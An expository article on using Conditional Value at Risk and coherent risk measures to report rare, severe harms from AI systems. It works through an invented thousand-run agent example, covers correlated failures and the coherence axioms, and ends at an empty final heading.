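# Conditional Value at Risk and coherent risk measures for reporting the worst harms of AI systems

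## Losses, percentiles and the average of the worst outcomes

Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Researchers in mathematical finance developed it around 2000 to fix defects in an older measure, Value at Risk (VaR), and engineers, roboticists and machine-learning researchers have since adopted it. It is the best-known coherent risk measure, meaning a rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number and satisfies four consistency axioms. Most runs of a decent AI system do no harm, a few do some, and very occasionally one does a great deal. CVaR is useful to people who test these systems because it averages only the worst runs, which an overall average would mix with the harmless ones.

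A loss is the harm of one outcome written as a number, with larger numbers for worse harm. Scoring harm is a hard problem, but dollars will do for now. A loss distribution lists the possible losses and the probability of each.

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent 1,000 times in a test environment and puts a price on the damage from each run. The agent and the figures are invented, and we will call this the thousand-run example.

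| Loss in one run | Runs | Total loss | Share of runs at or below this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 960 | $0 | 96.0% |
| $1,000 | 25 | $25,000 | 98.5% |
| $10,000 | 10 | $100,000 | 99.5% |
| $100,000 | 4 | $400,000 | 99.9% |
| $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 | 100% |

Suppose also that no single run could cost more than $10,000,000. This cap doesn't affect the basic figures, but it matters a lot when considering losses that nobody has seen yet. For now, treat the 1,000 runs as the whole distribution, each with probability 1/1,000. A real tester has only a sample, and its tail figures can differ greatly from those of the full distribution.

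### Mean, VaR and CVaR

The mean loss is $1,525, which is the total loss of $1,525,000 divided by 1,000 runs. No run in the table costs $1,525, or anything between $1,000 and $10,000.

For VaR, first pick a tail fraction, alpha (α), which is the share of worst outcomes of interest. Then line the runs up from best to worst. VaR is the loss at which the worst share begins. In symbols, with L for the loss of a random run:

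VaR = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 1 − α

With a tail fraction of 5%, this is VaR95, the 95th percentile of losses. It is $0 here because 96% of the runs cost nothing. Only 98.5% of runs cost $1,000 or less, so VaR99, the 99th percentile, falls in the next group, at $10,000.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, described VaR as the minimum loss in the worst x% of cases, and found it strange that risk managers asked for this more often than for anything else. The example supports their complaint, since VaR99 stays at $10,000 even if the single worst loss rises from $1,000,000 to the $10,000,000 cap. CVaR fixes this by measuring the expected loss in those same worst cases.

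The tail count is the number of observations in the worst share, which is the tail fraction times the sample size. For CVaR95 it is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The worst 50 runs are the 40 that did damage plus ten that cost nothing, so CVaR95 is $1,525,000 / 50 = $30,500. For CVaR99 the tail count is 10. The worst ten runs are the million-dollar run, the four at $100,000 and five of the ten at $10,000. Together they cost $1,450,000, so CVaR99 is $145,000. If the worst loss were raised to the cap, CVaR99 would be $1,045,000.

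The gap between VaR and CVaR can be just as wide with less artificial numbers. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, uses 100,000 loss values from a study of earthquake damage around Vancouver over 50 years. The average of the worst 10% is 28.92 billion Canadian dollars and the largest is 373 billion, but the 90th percentile is 4.39 billion, which could make the region look resilient.

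CVaR equals the mean loss when the tail fraction is 100%, and it approaches the largest possible loss as the fraction shrinks towards zero. Someone has to choose the fraction, and readers can't interpret a CVaR figure unless they know what it is.

### Ties, and a mistake that is easy to make

Many people would calculate CVaR95 by finding VaR95 and averaging every loss at or above it. In the thousand-run data, VaR95 is $0 and every run has a loss of at least $0, so this method averages all 1,000 runs. The result is $1,525, which is the mean of the whole dataset and a twentieth of the correct figure. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR95 includes 40 runs and gives $38,125, which is too high.

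This happens because 960 runs tie at exactly zero, and the edge of the worst 5% falls inside that group. CVaR95 includes ten of them and leaves out the other 950. Which ten it includes makes no difference, since they all have the same loss. Such ties are common in AI testing, because harm data from any reasonably safe system will have many runs at zero.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, resolved this by counting only as much of the probability at VaR as is needed to fill the worst share. CVaR is then a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the losses strictly above VaR. At the 95% level, ten of the 50 tail runs are at VaR and 40 are above it, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and CVaR is 0.2 × $0 + 0.8 × $38,125 = $30,500. They also proved that CVaR is never less than the "at or above" average and never more than the "strictly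 above" average, where the latter exists. All three are equal when no outcomes tie at VaR.

The same paper has a definition that needs no special treatment of ties at all:

CVaR = the minimum over x of { x + E[max(L − x, 0)] / α }

Here x is any trial threshold, max(L − x, 0) is the excess, or the part of a loss above x, and E is the expected value. The formula divides the average excess over all runs by the tail fraction, adds x, and takes the smallest result over all choices of x. With a finite list of outcomes, the expression is a straight line between neighboring loss values, so it is enough to try the loss values themselves.

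| Trial x | Average excess over x | Result for α = 5% | Result for α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,525 | **$30,500** | $152,500 |
| $1,000 | $1,485 | $30,700 | $149,500 |
| $10,000 | $1,350 | $37,000 | **$145,000** |
| $100,000 | $900 | $118,000 | $190,000 |

The smallest entries are the two CVaR figures from before, and each occurs where x equals the matching VaR. Raising x by one dollar adds a dollar to the first term and takes P(L > x)/α dollars off the second. This lowers the total as long as more than a fraction α of outcomes lie above x and raises it once fewer do, so the minimum is at VaR. There, the formula equals VaR plus the average excess over VaR in the worst fraction α of outcomes, which is the average loss in that fraction. In Royset's interpretation, a firm sets aside x dollars in advance, and each dollar of loss beyond that reserve counts 1/α times, or twenty times when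 α is 5%.

Rockafellar and Uryasev valued the formula mostly because it makes CVaR easy to minimize when choosing between portfolios or designs. Someone who only wants to report a figure can sort the runs and average the worst ones, as Acerbi and Tasche suggest. They round the tail count down to a whole number, which makes little difference in a large tail but can matter in a tiny one. In the thousand-run example, a tail fraction of 0.15% means 1.5 runs. The exact definition takes the worst run plus half of the next, so CVaR is ($1,000,000 + $50,000) / 1.5 = $700,000. Rounding down leaves only the worst run, which gives $1,000,000.

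Splitting the tie also keeps CVaR from jumping when the level changes slightly. Raising the level from 99.5% to 99.6% increases VaR from $10,000 to $100,000 and the "at or above" average from $100,000 to $280,000, but it increases CVaR only from $280,000 to $325,000. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved that CVaR changes continuously with the level for any distribution, and showed by example that VaR and the simpler tail averages can jump.

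Specialists have also made mistakes about ties. Acerbi and Tasche pointed out that Georg Pflug, who had published an early proof that CVaR is coherent, equated CVaR with the "at or above" average without attaching any condition. For non-technical readers, Royset recommends the phrase "average of the worst" outcomes because "worst" is intuitive and also "sufficiently ambiguous to provide cover for the mathematician."

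### Names, signs and levels

CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk, tail value at risk and superquantile. Royset says that the definitions once differed slightly and that researchers now accept the names as synonyms. Treating them as synonyms is mostly safe in current work but not in older papers, which used some of these names for the rival averages. Those averages differ widely on the thousand-run data.

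| Quantity | At 95% | At 99% | Names, some of them from older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of losses at or above VaR | $1,525 | $100,000 | tail VaR, tail conditional expectation, lower CVaR |
| CVaR | $30,500 | $145,000 | expected shortfall, average value at risk, superquantile |
| Average of losses strictly above VaR | $38,125 | $280,000 | mean shortfall, upper CVaR |
| The same average, minus VaR | $38,125 | $270,000 | mean excess loss |

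Individual authors changed their usage over time. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) gave mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as other names for CVaR. By 2002 they were using these terms for three different quantities, none of them CVaR. Expected shortfall, by contrast, came to mean CVaR. The abstract of a talk, *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, uses it for the "strictly above" average and notes that Acerbi and co-workers had recently redefined it to match CVaR.

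Most of the names have a reason behind them. Average value at risk is a literal description, since CVaR95 is the average of VaR over every level from 95% to 100%. In the example, VaR is $0 for the first percentage point of that range, $1,000 for the next 2.5 points, $10,000 for one point, $100,000 for 0.4 and $1,000,000 for the last 0.1, and the weighted average is again $30,500. Acerbi and Tasche avoid the word "conditional" because it suggests an average over all outcomes that meet some condition on the loss, and when losses are tied there may be no condition that selects the right outcomes. For example, you can't pick out ten of 960 identical runs by the size of their loss. "Superquantile" was coined to avoid financial vocabulary, and engineers who use it, as in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021), like that it isn't tied to one field.

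Differences in sign and level conventions cause more practical trouble than differences in names. Much of the finance literature, including Acerbi and Tasche, works with profit, so losses are negative and the worst outcomes are the lowest numbers. A formula written for losses will average the best outcomes if it is applied to profit data. For the thousand-run agent, this mistake would give a CVaR95 of $0.

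Rockafellar and Uryasev write the level as 0.95 and Acerbi and Tasche write it as 0.05, but both mean the worst 5%. Someone who took 0.05 for a confidence level would average the worst 95% of runs and get about $1,605 instead of $30,500. Alpha is the tail fraction in Acerbi and Tasche, the confidence level in Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper, and the loss threshold in their 1999 paper. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define alpha as the tail fraction but then describe CVaR as an average over the "upper (1−α)-tail", which a reader used to the other convention could easily take for 95% of the distribution. It is safest to write "the average of the worst 5% of runs" and leave the symbols for the appendix.

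### Where the figure came from

In 1989 Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, asked for a daily report on the firm's risks. His request led to RiskMetrics, a method that the bank made freely available and whose 1994 technical document popularized VaR among investment banks. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) challenged VaR on theoretical grounds. It set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, one of which VaR lacks, and called measures with all four "coherent".

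Acerbi and Tasche describe a four-year impasse that began in 1997, when Artzner's group first published the idea of coherence. During that time, no known coherent measure was as simple and as widely applicable as VaR. Artzner and colleagues had discussed two candidates. The "at or above" average stops being coherent when outcomes tie. Worst conditional expectation is coherent, but calculating it requires knowing the whole underlying probability space, which nobody does in practice.

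Rockafellar and Uryasev published the minimum formula in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000. They assumed that losses vary smoothly with no ties, and explicitly left the general case for later. Their second paper covered it in 2002, in the same issue of the *Journal of Banking & Finance* as Acerbi and Tasche's proof that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same quantity. Parts of the idea are much older. Royset points out that statisticians had long used integrals of percentiles, which underlie the Lorenz curve, the standard graph of income inequality.

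Machine learning researchers have mainly used CVaR as a quantity to minimize in training, with a model's prediction error as the loss. Royset's survey lists uses in computer vision, fairness, reinforcement learning and federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. Reporting harm uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose.

The robotics literature is closer to the reporting problem. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. They also reject requiring that the car never crash, since such a car "would never leave the garage". As a middle ground, they imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk. For one run of the thousand-run agent, the deposit would be $1,525 if the agency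 used the mean, $30,500 if it used CVaR95, and $1,000,000 if it used the worst loss in the table.

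## When a tail figure says more than an average

Suppose Majumdar and Pavone's imaginary certification agency licenses the thousand-run agent for a million runs and collects the mean loss, $1,525, as a deposit for each run, for a total of $1.525 billion. Whether that is enough depends on whether the runs go wrong separately or together, which the table of losses doesn't show. The deposits will come within a few percent of the damage if the runs go wrong separately, but if they go wrong together, the agency will probably pay out nothing and could owe a trillion dollars. Some writers on AI risk insist on the tail and others are content with the average, and each side has a good case under conditions it doesn't always state.

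### The case for the tail

Many small harms and a few enormous ones can have the same average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate this with two imaginary file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks and so get the same score on an accuracy benchmark. When the first agent fails, it misnames a folder or misplaces a file, and someone fixes the mistake in seconds. The second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, similarly argue that a few departures from good behavior can decide whether a system counts as safe.

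Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, using twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three. They leave safety out because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon" and worry that averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

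This stops good consistency from hiding bad safety, but the safety score is still an expected value. It is one minus the probability of a violation times the mean severity of violations. A language model grades each violation as low, medium or high severity, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. Telling them apart requires separate figures for frequency and severity, which Rabanser and colleagues do report. The scale also caps the worst outcomes, since wiping a company's database can count for at most four times as much as a trivial lapse. In their results most violations were of low or moderate severity, and they warn that the rare severe ones do disproportionate harm.

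Aviation regulators class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and set a lower permitted probability for each step up in severity. The limit for catastrophic failures is below one per billion flight hours. An aircraft maker can't exceed that limit because it has an excellent record on minor failures.

When a failure is reversible, a developer can deploy a system, watch it fail and repair it. But Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that nobody can ethically test to failure when the failure might be a catastrophe, so the evidence will always be sparse and indirect. Navaie concludes that whoever claims a system is safe must bear the burden of proof, and that the evidence should be stronger when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. The aviation target of one in a billion is only an analogy here. It would mean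 very little for advanced AI, because researchers have no base rates, no stable system to measure and no full list of ways to fail.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that applies more strictly as the stakes rise. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, list the unknowns and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs independent replication or adversarial checking, a report from people who tried to break the result, and an audit of its uncertainties. A claim that someone will use to justify deployment has to meet all eight principles, which include matching the strength of the claim to quantified support and stating the remaining risk along with what would prove that statement wrong.

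Navaie also coded ten alignment papers as a pilot. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red-teaming or robustness, where such testing is the topic. None cited an independent check of its main claim. These results are only suggestive, because the pilot had ten papers and a single coder. The 95% interval for the share of papers reporting worst-case or adversarial results runs from 17% to 69%.

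Navaie's standard works better as a requirement for evidence than as a decision rule. It treats any non-zero chance of catastrophe as presumptively unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. It therefore gives a developer no way to decide how much to give up for a small cut in catastrophic risk, and it is hard to see what would allow Majumdar and Pavone's car on the road.

### The case for the average

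Risk is commonly defined as expected harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the standard quantitative meanings of risk, and *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* describes expected harm as a concept that risk analysts developed to measure the total risk of a technology. Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, a proposal for standard disclosures before deployment, also equate risk with the expected value of adverse outcomes. They want risk to be the common language of AI assessment, partly because non-technical managers already think about adverse events in terms of costs and benefits.

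Expected harm is easy to work with because it can be added across systems. If one agent has a mean loss of $1,525 and another has a mean loss of $400, the mean loss from running both is $1,925, regardless of how their failures are related. But adding two CVaR figures gives only an upper bound on the combined CVaR, a property called subadditivity. To get a more precise figure, an analyst has to know how often the bad outcomes coincide.

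Expected harm can also be used directly in a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a safeguard halves every loss in the thousand-run example and adds $500 to the cost of each run. It reduces the average loss by $762.50 per run, which is more than it costs, so an operator who expects many independent runs should buy it. An operator who knew only that CVaR95 falls from $30,500 to $15,250 couldn't tell whether the safeguard was worth $500 per run.

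The strongest argument for the average is in Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022). In Thoma's example, a rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But the designer of an automated rescue center chooses for every case at once. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

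Thoma's second case involves a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, and if it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 independent repetitions, staying kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, and the chance that it kills more than 250 is about 0.7%. As the number of cases grows, the policy with the lower average becomes almost certain to cause fewer deaths in total. Staying in the lane then means accepting extra deaths to avoid a risk that has nearly disappeared.

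Some risk analysts reject the premise that risk is an average. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They call "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless cite this paper as the source of their product formula. Kaplan and Garrick treat risk as the whole curve that gives the probability of reaching each level of damage. For the thousand-run agent, that curve falls from a 4% chance of any loss to a 0.1% chance of losing $1,000,000. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

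This objection also applies to CVaR, which is a single number, and Kaplan and Garrick say that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk. Tail figures also share a practical problem that Sherman and Eisenberg acknowledge with scoring risks by probability and impact. Without data on actual harm, the scores depend on the scorer's own weights, so they used check marks in their summary table instead. Data on extreme harm is usually even scarcer than data on ordinary harm.

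### A million runs, failing separately or together

Thoma stipulates that the repeated cases are independent, and the argument requires that assumption. The example of the thousand-run agent shows how much the conclusion depends on it.

The mean of the squared losses is about 1.041 billion. Subtracting the square of the mean and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about $32,200 for one run, which is 21 times the mean. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of their number, so for a million runs it is 1,000 times as large, or about $32 million. The expected total is a million times the mean for one run, or $1.525 billion. With this many runs, the total closely follows a normal distribution, whose worst 5% averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. CVaR95 of the total is therefore about $1.59 billion, only 4% more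 than the mean, so an operator who knows the mean learns little more about the bill from CVaR95.

Now suppose that one shared fault gives all the runs the same outcome. The total loss is then a million times a single draw from the loss table. It is zero with probability 96%, $1 billion with 2.5%, $10 billion with 1%, $100 billion with 0.4% and $1 trillion with 0.1%.

| | Runs fail independently | One fault decides every run |
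|---|---|---|
| Mean total | $1.525 billion | $1.525 billion |
| Standard deviation of the total | $32 million | $32 billion |
| Chance that the total exceeds $5 billion | practically zero | 1.5% |
| CVaR95 of the total | $1.59 billion | $30.5 billion |
| CVaR95 of a single run | $30,500 | $30,500 |

A company with $5 billion in reserve could ignore the tail in the first case but would face a 1.5% chance of ruin in the second. The mean is the same in both cases, and so is the CVaR of a single run, so neither reveals the difference in risk. Multiplying the single-run CVaR by a million gives the right CVaR for the total only if all the runs fail together. If they fail independently, the result is 19 times too high. Even a carefully estimated per-run tail figure can't show whether a fleet of agents is exposed to a common failure.

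Total dependence is an extreme case, and a tester would notice it if it were present during the test, because all 1,000 runs would have cost the same. But a fault can also arrive later, for example with a bad update or a change to a tool that every copy uses. Weak dependence does plenty of damage too. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total for n runs is

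σ × √( n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

where σ is the standard deviation for one run. With a million runs and a correlation of just 0.01, this comes to $3.2 billion, a hundred times the independent figure. A correlation that small would be very hard to spot in testing.

Errors in AI systems are likely to be somewhat correlated. Rabanser and colleagues note that classical results about combining several models assume independent errors, while agents built on language models often share training data and fail in correlated ways. Thoma's designer can decide for 100,000 cars at once because they all run the same program, which also makes their mistakes likely to coincide. So the average is most persuasive for large fleets of identical systems, where the assumption of independent errors is also weakest.

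### How CVaR can turn into the mean

Someone who decides to report the tail can still end up reporting the average by accident. Suppose that a run does harm with probability p, that every other run costs exactly zero, and that p is no larger than the tail fraction α. At least a share 1 − α of runs then costs nothing, so VaR is zero. Setting x to zero in Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum formula gives

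CVaR = 0 + E[max(L − 0, 0)] / α = E[L] / α

When the worst share of runs contains every harmful run, CVaR averages all of the harm over that share alone, so it equals the mean divided by the tail fraction. Because that fraction is fixed, CVaR ranks any two systems that meet this condition in the same order as the mean.

The thousand-run agent's CVaR95 adds no information to its average harm. The agent does harm in 4% of runs, which is less than 5%, so its CVaR95 of $30,500 is just the average, $1,525, divided by 0.05. A report that gave both figures would state the same fact twice while appearing to cover both the typical case and the bad case. If a single run had caused all $1,525,000 of damage, CVaR95 would still be $30,500.

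The three systems below differ in the way a tail figure is meant to reveal. Each causes either no loss or a loss of one fixed size.

| System | Mean | CVaR95 | CVaR99 | CVaR99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of $200,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1% chance of $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.1% chance of $10,000,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

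CVaR95 is the same for all three systems. CVaR99 separates the first from the other two, because it averages only the worst 1% of runs and the first system does harm in 5%. Separating the second from the third requires a smaller fraction still. CVaR95 can even reverse the ranking. If the third system's loss were $9,000,000, its CVaR95 would be $180,000, and it would look safer than a system that never costs more than $200,000.

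Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a more general version, titled "Rare failures make CVaR a mean". They work with returns, where higher is better, and show that CVaR moves exactly with the mean whenever the chance of falling short of the best possible return is below the tail fraction α. The harmless outcome therefore doesn't need to have zero loss. If every run has a loss of at least c, and fewer than a share α have a larger loss, CVaR is c plus 1/α times the excess over c, averaged over all runs.

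They also found this regime in language-model workflows. To estimate CVaR with as few model calls as possible, they scored each step of a workflow by how much uncertainty about it affected the tail figure, then did the same for the mean. If both sets of scores divide the budget of calls in the same way, there is nothing specific to the tail left to measure. One test used FinQA, a set of numerical questions about real financial reports, with a model that picked a candidate answer and reviewed it twice. The median distance between the two divisions was zero to three decimal places. Dividing the calls by the tail score was clearly worse than dividing them by the mean score in 15 of 16 comparisons, and clearly better in none. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark where the models failed more often, the two divisions differed. When the grading penalized confident mistakes, using the tail score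 gave smaller errors in 23 of 24 settings. Since AI developers work hard to make failures rare, I think readers of such reports should expect many CVaR95 figures for well-behaved systems to contain no more information than the mean.

When losses are never negative, multiplying CVaR by the tail fraction and dividing by the mean gives the share of all harm that falls in that worst fraction of runs. For the thousand-run agent, this share is 100% at the 95% level, 95% at the 99% level and 66% at the 99.9% level. CVaR95 is therefore just the mean divided by 5% and adds no information. CVaR99 adds only a little, since it is $145,000 and dividing the mean by 1% gives $152,500. The tail fraction must be below the harm rate for CVaR to be informative, but meeting that condition doesn't guarantee that it will be.

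### When to report a tail figure

The mean is enough when runs fail independently, the operator can repair or pay for any damage, and the harm is spread fairly evenly. It is also easier to explain than a tail figure. A tail figure is worth the extra effort when one of these conditions does not hold.

Shared faults are the clearest case for reporting a tail figure, which should be the CVaR of the total loss across runs rather than of a single run. The analyst has to state how strongly the runs depend on one another, because the same loss table can put that CVaR anywhere between $1.59 billion and $30.5 billion.

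The average is also less useful when harm is irreversible. An operator can set aside $1,525 from every run and use the money to restore a customer's database, but no number of harmless runs can make up for a death, and a company that has gone bankrupt can't benefit from a good long-run average. CVaR keeps the harmless runs from diluting such harm in the reported figure.

Concentrated harm can justify a tail figure even when the total is perfectly predictable. Suppose a million people each use the thousand-run agent once and the runs are independent. About 960,000 of them lose nothing, while about 1,000 lose $1,000,000 each and bear two-thirds of all the harm. The operator can budget for the total to within a few percent, but that does not reduce the losses of those 1,000 people. Thoma raises a related worry that expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, assigns the same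 value to harming one particular person for certain and to tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people to harm. When the same people are harmed repeatedly, the analyst should add up each person's losses before taking the tail, since a list of separate runs would not show who was harmed more than once.

In all of these cases, the tail fraction has to be smaller than the share of outcomes that do harm. For a single run of this agent, that rules out 5% and suggests either 1%, which puts ten runs in the tail, or 0.1%, which puts one there.

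## What coherence requires of a risk measure

A tester who picks a tail fraction has already assumed that averaging the tail is right, but there are many other ways to turn a loss table into one number. For the thousand-run agent, VaR95 gives $0, the largest observed loss gives $1,000,000, and the mean plus the variance, a popular choice in robotics, gives more than a billion. Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms to narrow the choice for financial risk, but the axioms apply to any harm scored as a loss.

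### The four axioms

A risk measure assigns a number ρ(L) to a loss L. We can think of ρ(L) as the deposit that Majumdar and Pavone's imaginary agency requires before it lets a robot operate.

Monotonicity compares two systems outcome by outcome:

If L ≤ L′ in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L′)

If an agent never does more damage than its rival, whatever happens, a coherent risk measure can't give it the higher figure. The mean plus the variance violates this axiom. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, four disturbances are equally likely. One controller does 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of damage, and another does 2, 2, 3 or 4. The second never does less damage than the first, yet its figure is 3.4375 and the first's is 3.75, because raising the lowest value brings the values closer together. In the thousand-run example, adding a dollar of damage to each of the 960 harmless runs would lower the figure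 by about 2,900.

Translation invariance deals with fixed costs:

ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c

If every run costs an extra $500, the risk figure rises by $500. The standard deviation fails this test, since a fixed cost doesn't change the spread. Majumdar and Pavone point out that subtracting ρ(L) from every loss leaves a risk of exactly zero, so ρ(L) is the smallest deposit that makes the task acceptable. (Papers that record profits instead of losses have a minus sign in this axiom.)

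Positive homogeneity deals with scale:

ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for every λ ≥ 0

Converting losses from dollars to cents should multiply the risk figure by 100 and change nothing else. The mean plus the variance fails this test too. For the thousand-run agent, it is about 1.04 billion when losses are in dollars, but about 1,040 when they are in thousands of dollars, which is only $1.04 million. The axiom also applies when the losses themselves change, so if every loss doubles, the risk must double.

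Subadditivity deals with combinations:

ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′)

Subadditivity requires that the risk measured for two systems together be no greater than the sum of their separate figures, as is the case with CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone interpret this axiom as encouraging diversification, since one robot may compensate for another's failure.

The mean satisfies all four axioms, and so does the maximum. Coherence therefore doesn't guarantee that a measure pays special attention to the tail.

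### How Value at Risk fails and why CVaR passes

Suppose two AI systems each have a 4% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss, and they fail independently.

| Outcome | Probability | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither system fails | 92.16% | $0 |
| Exactly one fails | 7.68% | $1,000,000 |
| Both fail | 0.16% | $2,000,000 |

Each system alone is harmless 96% of the time, so its VaR95 is $0. Both systems are harmless together only 92.16% of the time, so the pair's VaR95 is $1,000,000, but adding the two separate figures would give a reported risk of $0.

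CVaR95 does better on this example. For one system, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of 4% with a loss of $1,000,000 and 1% with no loss, which averages $800,000. For the pair, it consists of 0.16% with a loss of $2,000,000 and 4.84% with a loss of $1,000,000, which averages $1,032,000. This is well below $1,600,000, the sum of the two separate figures.

Föllmer and Weber (2015) show in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that the same problem arises whenever two failures are each too rare to affect VaR but the chance that at least one of them happens is high enough to affect it. A developer could exploit this by splitting a product with a 7.84% chance of harm into two modules and certifying them separately. Föllmer and Weber also note that VaR avoids this problem when losses are jointly normal and the tail fraction is at most 50%, but harm data with 960 zeros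 and one loss of $1,000,000 is far from normal.

Majumdar and Pavone give a different example against VaR. One option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At a tail fraction of 30%, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so it rates the option with the possible ten-billion loss as less risky. This is a good reason to distrust VaR, but it has little to do with subadditivity, because VaR leaves out the size of the worst losses even for a single system.

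CVaR is always subadditive. The pair's CVaR95 is the average combined loss in the 5% of scenarios where combined loss is highest, which equals the first system's average loss in those scenarios plus the second's. Neither system's average there can exceed its own CVaR95, because no 5% of scenarios is worse for a system than its own worst 5%. The pair's CVaR95 therefore can't exceed the sum of the two systems' CVaR95s. In the example, each system's average loss in the pair's worst 5% of scenarios is $516,000, compared with a CVaR95 of $800,000 on its own.

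Acerbi and Tasche prove the general case along these lines, and their proof depends on handling ties so that every tail contains exactly 5% of the probability. The "at or above" average doesn't do this. For one system, it averages all outcomes and gives $40,000. For the pair, it averages only the 7.84% of outcomes with a loss and gives about $1,020,000, nearly 13 times the sum of the separate figures. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of tail measures, presents this average as the intuitive way to think about CVaR, but the average is reliable only when no outcomes tie at VaR.

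### Coherence as a worst case over models

Coherent measures have a second description, called the dual representation, which tells a reporter what the figure assumes about probabilities.

Start with the measured probabilities, P. Now consider a different model, Q, which assigns other probabilities to the same outcomes, and work out the average loss under Q. Do this for every model in some chosen set and report the largest average:

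ρ(L) = the maximum, over all Q in the set, of E_Q[L]

Any measure built this way is coherent. The average under a single model satisfies the first three axioms, and taking the largest average preserves them. Subadditivity holds because the model that is worst for a pair of systems gives each system an average no higher than that system's own worst model does. Conversely, every coherent measure has this form for some set of models, though this is harder to prove and requires a technical continuity condition when there are infinitely many outcomes. Artzner and colleagues called this "the universality of scenario-based methods". Anyone who reports a coherent figure has therefore in effect chosen a set of models, which Majumdar and Pavone call the risk envelope.

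For the mean, the set contains only P. For the maximum, it contains every possible model. For CVaR, it contains every model that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as measured:

Q(outcome) ≤ P(outcome) / α

At a tail fraction of 5%, this means no outcome can become more than 20 times as likely. We find the worst model for the thousand-run agent by multiplying the probability of each loss by 20, starting with the largest loss, until the probabilities add up to 100%. The four groups of harmful runs account for 80%, which leaves 20% for the harmless ones.

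| Loss | Measured probability | Worst model for CVaR95 | Worst model for CVaR99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 50% | 0% |
| $0 | 96% | 20% | 0% |
| Average loss | $1,525 | $30,500 | $145,000 |

The averages in the last row are the mean and CVaR figures. So a CVaR95 of $30,500 also means that the average loss would be at most $30,500 as long as the test understated no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 20. This second reading is useful when conditions change between testing and deployment, but it doesn't account for outcomes that never occurred in the test, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 leaves it at zero. No run in the test cost $10,000,000, so none of these models assigns that loss any probability, although the cap allows it.

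### Other measures a reporter could choose

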